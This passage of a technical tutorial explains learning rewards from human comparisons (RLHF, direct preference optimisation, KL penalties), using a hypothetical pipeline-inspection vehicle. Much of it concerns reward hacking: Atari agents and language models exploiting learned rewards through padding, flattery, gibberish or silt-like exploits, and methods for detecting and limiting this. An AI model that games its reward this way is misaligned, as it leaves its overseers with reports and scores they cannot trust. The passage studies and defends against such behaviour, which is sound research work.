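| Q\*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | 89,210 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | 74,374 |

Agents trained on the true reward did better than agents trained on a learned reward in seven of the nine games. They also had far more information, since the labels used to learn a reward covered less than 1% of the agent's steps. Even so, agents with a learned reward did better than the expert in Breakout, Enduro and Pong, which they couldn't have done just by copying the expert.

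The failure in Seaquest is the most relevant to an underwater vehicle. The player controls a submarine that must surface before its air runs out, but the agent never learned to do this. Ibarz and colleagues had hidden the end of each game from the agent and replaced it with a small penalty. The agent gained more reward by staying down than it lost to the penalty, because it had extra time to shoot enemies and then started again. The comparisons also did not show how much more valuable it was to bring rescued divers to the surface than to shoot.

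The vehicle's simulator could create the same incentive. If the agent loses a few points for a flat battery and the next dive starts immediately with a full one, the best policy is to keep taking pictures until the power runs out. Running every simulated dive for the full 12 hours prevents this, provided that a vehicle without power stays on the seabed until the end and the inspectors compare clips of it there with clips of a vehicle that has surfaced safely.

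### How the method works for language models

A language model can already write sensible replies before anyone judges them, because its developers first train it to continue text from a very large collection, and usually then on examples of good answers. Labellers compare whole answers to the same question, and the reward model scores each answer as a whole instead of scoring each step. In the best-known early example, OpenAI's InstructGPT from 2022, labellers preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

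The reward model usually stays frozen while the policy trains on it. The developers can then collect comparisons of the new policy's answers, fit the model again and run another round. Since nobody corrects the reward model within a round, they need some other way to keep the policy near the kind of answer that labellers have judged. The usual one is a KL penalty, named after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler. It charges the policy for moving its probabilities away from those of a reference policy, normally the model as it was before this training:

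$$\text{objective} = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy gives answer y, π_ref(y) is the reference policy's probability, r(y) is the score from the reward model, and β is the weight of the penalty. The policy with the highest objective multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1:

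$$\pi^{*}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at first, with rewards of 1 and 0. If β is 0.5, the better answer gets a weight of e², or 7.39, and the worse one a weight of 1. The better answer's probability is then 7.39 divided by 8.39, or 88%. Going further would raise the reward but cost more than it gains:

| Probability of the better answer | Average reward | Penalty at β = 0.5 | Objective |
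|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 88% | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

If β is 0.1, the weight of the higher-scoring answer is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and its probability is over 99.9%. With such a weak penalty, the policy almost never produces the lower-scoring answer, even if the reward model has ranked the two answers wrongly.

A strong penalty limits how much training can raise the probability of good answers that were rare at the start. If the better answer starts with a probability of 1%, a β of 0.5 raises it only to about 7%, while a β of 0.1 raises it to 99.6%. Doubling both rewards has the same effect as halving β, so developers have to fix the scale of the reward model before they can choose a sensible penalty.

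A KL penalty is useful only if the reference policy already behaves reasonably well. The 2017 agents began with random policies, and penalising them for moving away from those would only have preserved aimless behaviour. The inspection vehicle can start from a better policy, one that copies the pilot's harbour runs. However, the vehicle can still end up in unfamiliar situations even if its actions stay close to that policy's. A slightly different thruster setting, held for a minute, can carry it to a place the pilot never visited and where the inspectors have never judged its behaviour.

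### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation, the method in Oh's experiments, is the most common way to adjust a policy from comparisons alone. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in 2023. It turns the formula for the best policy around, so that the policy's own probabilities imply a reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \text{constant}$$

The constant is the same for all answers to a question, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which depends only on the difference between two rewards. In the example, a policy that has moved from 50% to 88% implies a difference of 0.5 × ln 7.39 = 1, which matches the difference between the original rewards. A program can therefore fit the policy directly to people's judgements by supervised learning, without generating new answers during training.

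Direct optimisation is simpler, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that hardly anyone used it for a long time but that it has attracted new interest, mainly for language models. They also point out that developers can test a separate reward model on its own, and that the agent can use it to learn from unlabelled behaviour. The inspection vehicle depends on this second advantage because its inspectors will judge only about eleven of its 2,000 hours of practice. A method that learned only from labelled clips would leave the rest unused.

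### Automatic checks and AI graders beside human judgements

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward for language models. A program can check a maths answer against the known solution or run code through tests, so no labeller has to choose between two attempts. For open-ended requests, where no such check exists, developers still fit reward models to comparisons, but an AI model often makes the comparisons instead of a person.

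DeepSeek described a mixture of this kind in its 2025 paper on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Fixed rules scored the model's answers to maths, programming and logic problems. For general requests, a reward model trained on another DeepSeek model's comparisons scored how helpful the answers were. The developers used such preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because longer use led to reward hacking. Human comparisons may still be worth collecting, since the mixture of human and AI comparisons in *Hybrid Preferences* did better than AI comparisons alone. These examples don't show how much human judgement goes into the leading commercial models, whose developers rarely publish the proportions.

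The vehicle's simulator could also run automatic checks, since it records every contact, every metre of pipe photographed and the charge left at the end of a dive. The owner could write rewards for these and have the inspectors judge only picture quality and closer looks at suspected cracks. But somebody would have to set the relative weights by hand, which the comparisons were meant to avoid. Checks are most useful where no trade-off is acceptable, as when the vehicle doesn't return and the dive has failed however good its pictures were.

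### Real robots in 2026

Recent work on physical robots has changed the method to save practice time, human labels or both. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a single reward model for many tasks on more than a million recordings from 21 robot platforms. Given a video and a written instruction, the model estimates how far the task has progressed and whether it has succeeded. They also trained it on comparisons that a program generated without new human judgements. The program ranked successful attempts above failed ones, the right task above a wrong one, and ordinary videos above versions in which part of the action ran backwards.

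The comparisons improved the model. Liang and colleagues measured how well its scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts in unfamiliar scenes, on a scale where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no relation. The result was 0.31 with training on progress alone, 0.54 with comparisons added, and 0.64 when those comparisons also included failed attempts.

They then used ROBOMETER to train a real robot arm that already had a general-purpose policy. On a one-stage task, success rose from 20% to 85% in 45 minutes or less, and people only had to reset the scene. With the rival reward model RoboReward, success reached 55%, partly because it often gave the maximum score when the arm picked up the wrong object. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70% with ROBOMETER and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so 85% means 17 successes, and the true rate could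 plausibly be between about 62% and 97%.

Freeform Preference Learning, in which Torne and colleagues collect judgements of named qualities, keeps the repeated rounds of the original loop but doesn't use trial and error within a round. Instead, each round retrains the policy on all the recordings so far and their scores. On the four real-robot tasks, the method beat the next best by an average of 38 percentage points.

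The policy can also combine qualities that never occurred together in its data. In a simulated task, the recordings showed a robot placing a part on the left peg quickly and slowly, but on the right peg only slowly. When the researchers asked for fast placement on the right peg, the robot was faster there than in any of the recordings. This is encouraging evidence of flexibility, but it also means that a vehicle acting alone could behave in ways nobody has judged.

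*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes its comparisons from live corrections. A person watches a robot arm and takes over when it is about to make a mistake. The program records the person's action as better than the one the policy had proposed. The main reward is 1 when an image classifier detects success and 0 otherwise. The program also uses the pairs directly, without fitting a reward model to them, to push the policy towards the person's actions and away from the rejected ones. Another network learns to make this push stronger where the person's action still has a higher expected reward than the policy's own, and weaker in situations where nobody has intervened.

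After training, Mo and colleagues tested how well the arm worked without human help. It succeeded 100% of the time at pressing a bell, 70% at pushing a ball and 68% at moving a sandbag. The best of five other methods reached 100%, 46% and 66%, so their method had a clear advantage only at pushing the ball. When the team removed the success reward and trained on the corrections alone, success at pressing the bell fell to 34%.

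These tasks took the arm two to eight seconds on average, and Mo and colleagues found that learning became harder as tasks grew longer. A 12-hour dive is several thousand times as long. The vehicle's pilot could still make such corrections during the cabled harbour runs, where a person can take control in time. The corrections would add evidence about real water and thrusters, which the simulator can only approximate.

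## How agents exploit a learned reward

The learning algorithm trains the vehicle to do whatever scores highest on the reward model, mostly during practice that no inspector will watch. Some of the resulting behaviour is good inspection, but some scores well only because the reward model overrates it and nobody has corrected the error. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores high on the reward model but low on the true reward. Ordinary training is enough to produce it, without any intention to cheat.

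### Why training finds the errors

A reward model scores some clips too high and others too low, so its errors partly cancel out on clips drawn at random. Training an agent on the model's scores upsets this balance, because the agent stops using manoeuvres that the model underrates and makes more use of those it overrates. Once the agent drops a manoeuvre, the error in its score has no further effect, so the errors that shape the agent's behaviour are mostly overestimates.

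Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case, where the predicted reward is the true reward plus an unrelated random error. If both follow a bell curve around zero, behaviour with a predicted reward of x̂ has an average true reward of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

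X is the true reward, Z is the error, and Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the errors have a quarter of the variance of the true reward, the agent gets 80% of the reward the model predicts. Further training still helps, because the true reward rises whenever the predicted reward does. But in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the true reward eventually fell, so errors of this mild kind can't be the whole explanation.

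A rare but large error in the predicted reward can make the true reward fall. Suppose a program generates random passes over a weld and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. True rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. In one pass out of 1,000, however, drifting silt glitters in the lamplight and the reward model scores the glitter as fine detail. Its predicted reward for this pass is 10, but the true reward is −5. These numbers are illustrative averages.

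| Passes tried | Predicted reward | True reward without the silt error | Chance of meeting glittering silt | True reward with the silt error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1% | 1.3 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 2.9 | 63% | −2.1 |

The program almost never encounters the glittering silt in ten tries, but it usually does in 1,000, and then it picks that pass. A reinforcement learning algorithm can find such an error in the learned reward faster than random tries, because it repeats and extends anything that scores a little better than expected.

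Unfamiliar behaviour doesn't automatically score high. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that leading reward models for text gave random gibberish low scores, but scored gibberish optimised against them higher than good answers.

### What happened when the labels stopped

In one of their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start of training. Some agents trained this way to play Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

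The team's explanation is that an agent meets different situations as it improves, so a reward model fitted to its early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player misses most balls, so clips of its play probably taught the reward model that missing is bad but contained few examples of winning a point.

A year later, Ibarz and colleagues tested reward models that had received labels throughout a successful training run. For each game, they took the reward model from their best run, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a reward model that was still being updated. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where their predicted reward rose while their game score collapsed.

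A program had labelled the clips from the game score, so human error can't explain these failures. A more likely explanation is that the labels had corrected the mistakes in the learned reward that affected the original agent, while the new agent took a different route through the game and encountered other mistakes.

Timing was one source of such mistakes. Ibarz and colleagues found that predicted and true rewards matched less well over 25 steps than over 1,000, and that agents could exploit rewards that came at slightly the wrong moment. If the vehicle's reward model gave the reward as a weld came into view, just before the vehicle took the picture, the vehicle could collect the reward without taking the picture.

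Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. Agents trained with fresh labels also exploited their reward models sometimes, especially when the labels contained mistakes, but their game scores recovered. Most of the labels came from a program that recognised every loss of points, so the experiments tested fresh labels under good conditions.

### How far an agent can safely optimise

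Developers who train a language model on a frozen reward model need to know how far they can optimise against it before the results get worse. Gao and colleagues measured this using a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. They treated its scores as the true reward and had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers. They then fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

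They optimised language models against the smaller reward models in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. The other way was reinforcement learning. In both cases the true reward first rose and then fell, following these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

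R is the gain in true reward, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. A KL penalty grows with this divergence. α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly errors reduce it. Both depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

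The true reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at

$$d^{*} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^{*}) = \beta d^{*}$$

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4. The peak is then at d = e^1.5, or 4.48. The predicted reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to d in the experiments, so the table lets it grow by 1.25 per unit of d (illustrative numbers):

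| d | KL divergence | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.50 | 1.45 |
| 4.48 | 20 | 5.60 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 10.00 | 1.35 |
| 12.18 | 148 | 15.23 | 0 |

Nothing in the predicted reward marks the peak. Someone who sees only that column would keep training until the whole gain had gone.

Larger reward models and more labels led to higher true rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted little better than chance. That is the vehicle's whole budget, but the threshold probably depends on the task, since the simulated robots of 2017 learned from 700 comparisons. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance, so the larger policy didn't exploit the reward model more in this experiment.

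Later experiments found the same rise and fall. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced it with another family of language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods such as direct preference optimisation, which have no separate reward model to exploit. Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted those results well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the decline. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats padding, flattery and invented reasoning as complementary ways language models widen the gap between predicted and true reward.

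Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the gain:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given answer suits the current question. The logarithm appears because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers. In their model, labels reveal nothing about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than pick the best one it has information about. The best of N random draws lies at most about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average.

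When p is 1, the gain is at most 4.1 standard deviations with 2,000 comparisons, 4.2 with 4,000, and 5.5 with 2 million. With 2,000 comparisons, the limit stops rising once K reaches 8.3, so moving the policy further only adds risk. Aouad and colleagues tested the square-root-of-a-logarithm pattern with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth, and found that it explained 97 to 99% of the variation.

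This result counts against relying on a large stock of labels to make a frozen reward model safe, but it applies less directly to the vehicle. Labels on one weld do provide some information about the next. The formula also assumes that people choose the pairs without knowing which behaviour will matter, whereas inspectors who judge throughout training see what the vehicle is currently doing.

### Fresh labels

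Fresh labels correct an error in the learned reward once the agent begins to exploit it, because the inspectors are then shown clips of the behaviour that the reward overrates. If the vehicle starts stirring up glittering silt, clips of silt appear among the pairs, the inspectors reject them, and the next refit lowers their reward.

Random sampling can miss a new exploit for a while, though. Late in training, the vehicle's schedule provides about 12 random pairs, or 24 clips, per 100 hours. If an exploit appears in 1% of clips, there is a 21% chance that the 24 include it. At 5% the chance is 71%, and at 20% it is over 99%. The owner can shorten the delay by also picking clips with unusually high predicted reward, because an exploit must have high predicted reward to attract the agent.

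Labels correct an exploit only if the labeller recognises it, so they fail when the fault is not visible in the clip. They also did not prevent the reward pits in Atari, which formed while people were still judging the agent's behaviour.

### Ensembles

Disagreement within an ensemble can expose an exploit, but averaging the scores, as Christiano and colleagues did, gives little protection. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that one model's large overestimate can raise the average enough to attract the agent. It describes two more cautious rules. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score in the ensemble. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation combines the average with the variance of the scores, so that disagreement lowers the reward:

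$$r = \text{average} - \lambda \times \text{variance}$$

Suppose three reward models score a pass with glittering silt at 9, 2 and 1, and they all score a clean pass at 3. With λ at 0.2, the rules give (illustrative numbers):

| Pass | Average | Lowest score | Average minus 0.2 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glittering silt | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Clean | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Only averaging the models' scores favours the silt. Using the lowest score protects the agent as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the behaviour, but it can hold back performance. One model may give a low score to a new and better way of passing a weld because no clip has shown it.

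In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, ensembles of three separate models, or one model with three output layers, largely prevented the fall in true reward that occurred with a single ordinary model. The model with three output layers did about as well as the separate models and needed less computing. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in a 2024 paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". If all three models in the example score the silt at 9, each of the rules still recommends it.

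### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty is meant to limit exploitation by keeping the policy near familiar answers. Gao and colleagues found that it only had the effect of stopping training early. A stronger penalty halted the policy sooner, but once the policy had moved a given distance, the true reward was the same whatever the penalty's strength. The predicted reward at that distance was higher with a penalty, so the penalty widened the gap between predicted and true reward. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

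A recent experiment suggests that caution at the start of training could even increase reward hacking. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a language model by direct preference optimisation, each with a different strength of penalty for departing from the reference policy. They then trained each version further on the average score of three reward models and tested it on school-level maths problems. Their measure of accumulated hacking rose with the strength of the initial penalty, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

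This evidence is too weak to act on. It comes from three settings and one family of models, and the settings with a stronger penalty in initial training also had a stronger one in later training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of initial caution. The hacking measure adds up the periods when predicted reward had grown more than maths accuracy, relative to their starting values, but for most of the training accuracy had grown more. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a cautious start makes the model's answers less varied, yet variety barely differed between the three versions, and the proof in their appendix implies that a stronger penalty increases it. Still, a policy that starts close to familiar behaviour can exploit the reward model later.

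Early stopping is simpler than a KL penalty. The owner saves the policy after every round and keeps the one that inspectors rate best. But α and β are unknown without the true reward, so the owner can't calculate in advance where the true reward will peak and has to find the peak with new judgements.

Stopping at the peak doesn't guarantee a policy free of exploits. A vehicle could start scraping one type of joint while its pictures of the rest of the pipe improve enough to raise its average rating.

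### Penalties for exploits as they appear

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, keep the reward model fixed and subtract points for exploits as they find them. Every five training steps, one language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It can add one habit at a time to a list. A smaller model then checks every new answer against the list, and the reward becomes

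$$r = r_{\text{model}} - 0.5 \times \text{number of listed habits in the answer}$$

A habit leaves the list when it no longer appears in the sampled answers. Baldo and colleagues tried this on counselling replies and short stories, using outside benchmarks to estimate true quality:

| Task | Reward model alone, best | Reward model alone, end | With penalties, best | With penalties, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
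| Counselling | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories | 58.9 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, the predicted reward kept rising as quality fell. Stopping training early at exactly the right time would have avoided the fall, but the results would still have been worse than with penalties. The same language model wrote the penalties and graded the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured the method, but penalties still gave better results when another model did the grading.

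The method can't prevent an exploit from starting, because it detects a habit only after the habit has appeared in several answers. Checking every answer also takes extra computation. The vehicle's owner could apply some penalties with less computation by using the simulator's log, for example by subtracting points when the vehicle approaches the same weld for a third time without photographing anything new. But the agent may find ways around these hand-written rules.

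Baldo and colleagues also tested whether they could use the list of exploits to repair the reward model itself. They made about 15,000 new pairs, in which a high-scoring answer with none of the listed exploits was preferred to an answer with at least one, and added them to the roughly 30,000 original pairs. They retrained the reward model on the combined set and used it to train the counselling policy. Quality again rose and then fell while the predicted reward kept climbing, and most of the exploits were new. The reward model's accuracy on test pairs barely changed with retraining, from 78.5% to 78.6%, so it did not indicate that the policy could still exploit the model.

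This result is evidence against repairing a reward model once and then freezing it again. It is weaker evidence about labelling throughout training, because nobody corrected the new exploits as they appeared. The new pairs could also have carried over some of the old model's errors, because a program assembled them partly using that model's scores.

For the vehicle, new labels are the main defence because they can correct errors that nobody predicted. A cautious ensemble can discourage doubtful behaviour until the inspectors have seen it. If both fail, the owner can return to a saved policy.

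### Noticing exploitation while training runs

The clearest sign of exploitation is that the predicted reward rises while people's new judgements of the behaviour get worse. If both fall, the likely problem is instead that the learning algorithm is failing to maximise the reward.

Ordinary comparisons can hide a decline. When both clips come from the current policy, one of them usually wins, however bad they both are. The owner therefore needs a fixed point of comparison, such as the policy saved after 600 simulated hours. Every 200 hours, a program pairs 40 random clips of the current policy with 40 of the saved one, without showing the inspectors which is which. The current reward model scores both sets, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference into an expected share of wins (illustrative numbers):

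| Simulated hours | Average lead in predicted reward | Expected wins for the current policy | Actual wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.4 | 60% | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 71% | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| 1,200 | 1.6 | 83% | 15 of 40 (38%) |

With 40 pairs, chance alone can shift the share by about 15 percentage points in either direction. The results at 800 and 1,000 hours fit the reward model's predictions, but the result at 1,200 hours doesn't. The schedule provides 108 pairs per 200 hours at this stage, which is enough for these checks, and the answers can be used in the next refit.

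The owner can spot some warning signs without labels, such as a habit that spreads to situations where it makes no sense. In the experiment by Baldo and colleagues, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60% without penalties, and almost every story came to contain the word "galactic". The vehicle might similarly make the same sideways swing at every joint, whether or not there is anything to see. The owner can also look for predicted rewards above those of any clip the inspectors have judged, growing disagreement within the ensemble, or a fall in the metres of new pipe photographed per hour. Each of these signs can have an innocent cause, but is a reason to look at clips sooner.

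When a check fails, the owner should pause training and watch the clips whose predicted reward has risen most. If they show the vehicle stirring up silt beside a weld, the inspectors then compare perhaps 40 such clips with clean passes, using the pairs reserved for unexpected behaviour. These clips should include different welds, depths and thrusters, since a reward model trained on only one version of the exploit may learn to reject only that version. If the inspectors prefer the silt clips, the problem is their view or their instructions, and refitting the model would only strengthen the error.

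After the refit, the program checks that clips with silt now score below clean passes, including some clips held out of the refit. Training then resumes from the policy saved at 1,000 hours, because the later policy has learned the habit and may rarely try anything else. The owner runs the next check after 50 hours instead of 200. If the vehicle finds another way to exploit silt, the reward model may lack the information to recognise it. For example, its inputs may cover too short a period to connect the thruster with the cloud. In that case, more labels won't help until the owner changes the inputs.

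## Testing before supervision ends

At the end of training, the owner has a policy that will control the vehicle and the reward model that trained it. The owner needs to test both, even though only the policy goes to sea, because the inspectors have watched only a small part of the policy's practice and the owner relies on the reward model to believe that the rest went well.

Most of the tests are more useful for deciding to stop than for deciding to go ahead. A reward model is unfit for use if it predicts the inspectors' answers badly, but even when it predicts them well, the policy trained with it can still be bad.

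### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

The cheapest test uses pairs that the inspectors judged but the program kept out of the fitting. The program counts how often the reward model gives the higher total to the clip that the inspector preferred. For the vehicle, the result might look like this (illustrative numbers):

| Held-out pairs | Number | Predicted correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare pipe | 120 | 108 | 90% |
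| Welds and cracks | 50 | 43 | 86% |
| Silt and near contact | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| All | 200 | 169 | 85% |

The overall accuracy looks good, but in silt and near contact the reward model may be no better than guessing. With only 30 pairs, chance can shift the measured accuracy by about 18 percentage points in either direction. The owner therefore needs to measure accuracy separately in each kind of situation, with enough pairs for a meaningful result.

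The figure also has a ceiling. If the inspectors make random mistakes in 7% of their answers, even a perfect reward model will agree with only 93% of the answers. For chatbots, the ceiling is probably much lower, because people want different things from an answer. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) fitted ten language models to a public collection of human choices between chatbot answers. None reached 0.74 on ROC-AUC, a measure that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Adding four measured features, including the length of the answer and a toxicity score, raised the best result to 0.84.

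That is a large gain in predicting people's choices, but the improved model wouldn't necessarily train a better chatbot. If people tend to choose longer answers, length helps to predict their choices, and a policy trained on those predictions can earn reward by padding its answers. The clearest warning against relying on accuracy is still Tien's robot arm, which usually missed its target even though its reward model was highly accurate.

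### How a rare error can ruin a policy

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) work out when a small average error guarantees a good policy. They measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best possible policy. Regret is scaled from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

A sufficiently low expected error in the reward model provably keeps regret low. However, for any fixed level of error, there are realistic datasets on which a reward model can meet that level and still produce a policy with high regret.

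Suppose the vehicle meets only two kinds of step. Ordinary inspection is worth 1 point per step, and the reward model scores it correctly. Hovering in glittering silt is worth nothing, but the reward model overvalues it by 10 (illustrative numbers):

| Kind of step | Share of the data | True reward | Predicted reward | Contribution to average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inspection | 99.9% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
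| Glittering silt | 0.1% | 0 | 10 | 0.01 |

The average error is 0.01, or 1% of the range of true rewards, which is low enough to pass almost any test. But the policy that maximises the predicted reward goes to the silt and stays there. The predicted reward there is 10 points per step and the true reward is 0, so the policy's regret is 1, the worst possible.

Held-out comparisons may not include the problem. The 200 pairs contain 400 clips, and if one clip in 1,000 shows glittering silt, there is a 67% chance that none of the 400 does.

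In an online summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the average error ε that is low enough to guarantee a regret below L:

$$\epsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{\text{range } J}{\text{range } R} \cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a) \cdot L$$

Range R is the difference between the highest and lowest true reward for a step, and range J is the difference between the total rewards of the best and worst policies. D(s, a) is the share of the data in which the agent takes action a in situation s, so the formula depends on the rarest combination. In the example, the vehicle can spend a whole dive on either kind of step, which makes (1 − γ) × range J equal to range R. To guarantee a regret below 10%, the average error must be less than 0.001 × 0.1 / 1.41, or 0.00007. The example's error is about 140 times that limit. A real dive has far more than two kinds of step. If the rarest makes up a millionth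 of the data, the limit is a thousand times lower.

Better data can't always solve this. Suppose 100 bad policies each lead to completely different situations. However the owner divides up the data, at least one policy's situations make up no more than 1% of it, so the learned reward can be disastrously wrong in those situations while its average error is only 0.01. Lukas Fluri's example is a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. It could give a harmful answer in countless styles, such as replacing every space with a cat emoji, and the training data can't cover them all. Fluri and colleagues also show that similar problems remain when a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference policy.

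The worst-case analysis covers whether a bad reward model could pass the test, but not how likely training is to produce one. Neural networks often do better than their worst case, so the owner can't conclude that the vehicle's reward model has a ruinous error, only that a low average error doesn't rule one out. Looking for such an error requires letting an agent search for high predicted reward.

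### Comparing the learned reward with a known one

In a benchmark with a true reward, experimenters can compare the learned reward with it directly. After successful training, Ibarz and colleagues froze the policy and the reward model, then plotted predicted reward against game score for stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. If the reward model matches the score up to scale and an added constant, all the points lie on a straight line.

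In Q\*bert, the reward model trained on human answers matched the score poorly over 25 steps, because it didn't distinguish between the agent covering one tile and covering two, but it matched well over 1,000 steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward model trained on synthetic labels matched the score, but the one trained on human answers did not.

Yet Montezuma's Revenge is also one of the three games in which a new agent exploited a frozen reward model trained on synthetic labels. Such a plot covers only the situations that one trained agent visits, so it can look good while the reward model has serious errors elsewhere.

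The vehicle has no true reward to plot, but its simulator records some of the things the owner cares about. A program can compare the predicted reward for each ten-minute stretch with the number of bumps and the metres of new pipe photographed. If predicted reward rises with the number of bumps, something is wrong. If it falls, the reward model at least gets the direction right, but the plot doesn't show whether it penalises bumps enough.

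Distance measures reduce such a comparison to one number. The best known is EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020. It ignores differences that can't change the best policy, including shaping that pays the agent for reaching a promising position and charges it the same amount for leaving. To cancel this shaping, a program adjusts each step's reward by the average reward for random moves from where the step starts and from where it ends. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards:

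$$\text{distance} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they are equivalent, 0.71 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits regret, even when the world responds differently to the agent's actions. They also found that the distance predicted how well policies trained on the reward would perform.

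EPIC's random moves include impossible ones, such as a jump from one end of the pipe to the other, for which a learned reward may be meaningless. In 2022, Wulfe and colleagues addressed this weakness with DARD, which uses a model of the world's behaviour to keep the comparison close to possible moves. In their simulated tests, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did. In 2023, Skalse and colleagues proposed another family of measures, STARC, which gives both upper and lower limits on worst-case regret.

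All these measures need a second reward function for comparison. The vehicle's owner could fit one reward model to each inspector's answers and measure the distance between the two. A large distance would be a warning, but a small one could mean that both models share a mistake.

### Benchmarks for reward models

Developers of language models also test reward models on standard collections of questions, each with a good answer and one or more worse ones. How well the results predict a trained policy's performance depends on how developers use the reward model.

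Malik and colleagues published one such collection, RewardBench 2, in 2025. Reward models' scores on it correlated closely with the quality of the results when the models were used to pick the best of several answers. The correlation was weaker for reinforcement learning, where a high-scoring reward model could still train a policy badly if the two came from different families of language models.

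Another 2025 paper, by Razin and colleagues, helps explain why accuracy isn't enough. They proved that a policy can learn very slowly from even a perfectly accurate reward model if the model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy currently does. For example, the vehicle's reward model might score a collision 10 points below a clean pass, but a sharp pass only 0.001 points above a blurred one. The model would rank every pair correctly, but the vehicle would learn little from it except to avoid collisions. A less accurate model with larger score differences between clean passes could produce a better inspector.

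Oprea and Bâra describe a growing consensus that a reward model must also be useful for training and remain stable when a policy optimises against it. No public benchmark covers pipeline inspection. The owner can build a small one from staged clips, but it will contain only the mistakes somebody thought to stage.

### Training a new agent from scratch

The relearning test is meant to find mistakes that nobody anticipated. The owner freezes the final reward model, trains a new agent on it from a random policy, and compares the new agent's behaviour with the original's. If the reward model has captured the goal, the new agent should do about as well. The Atari experiments with frozen reward models were an early version of this test.

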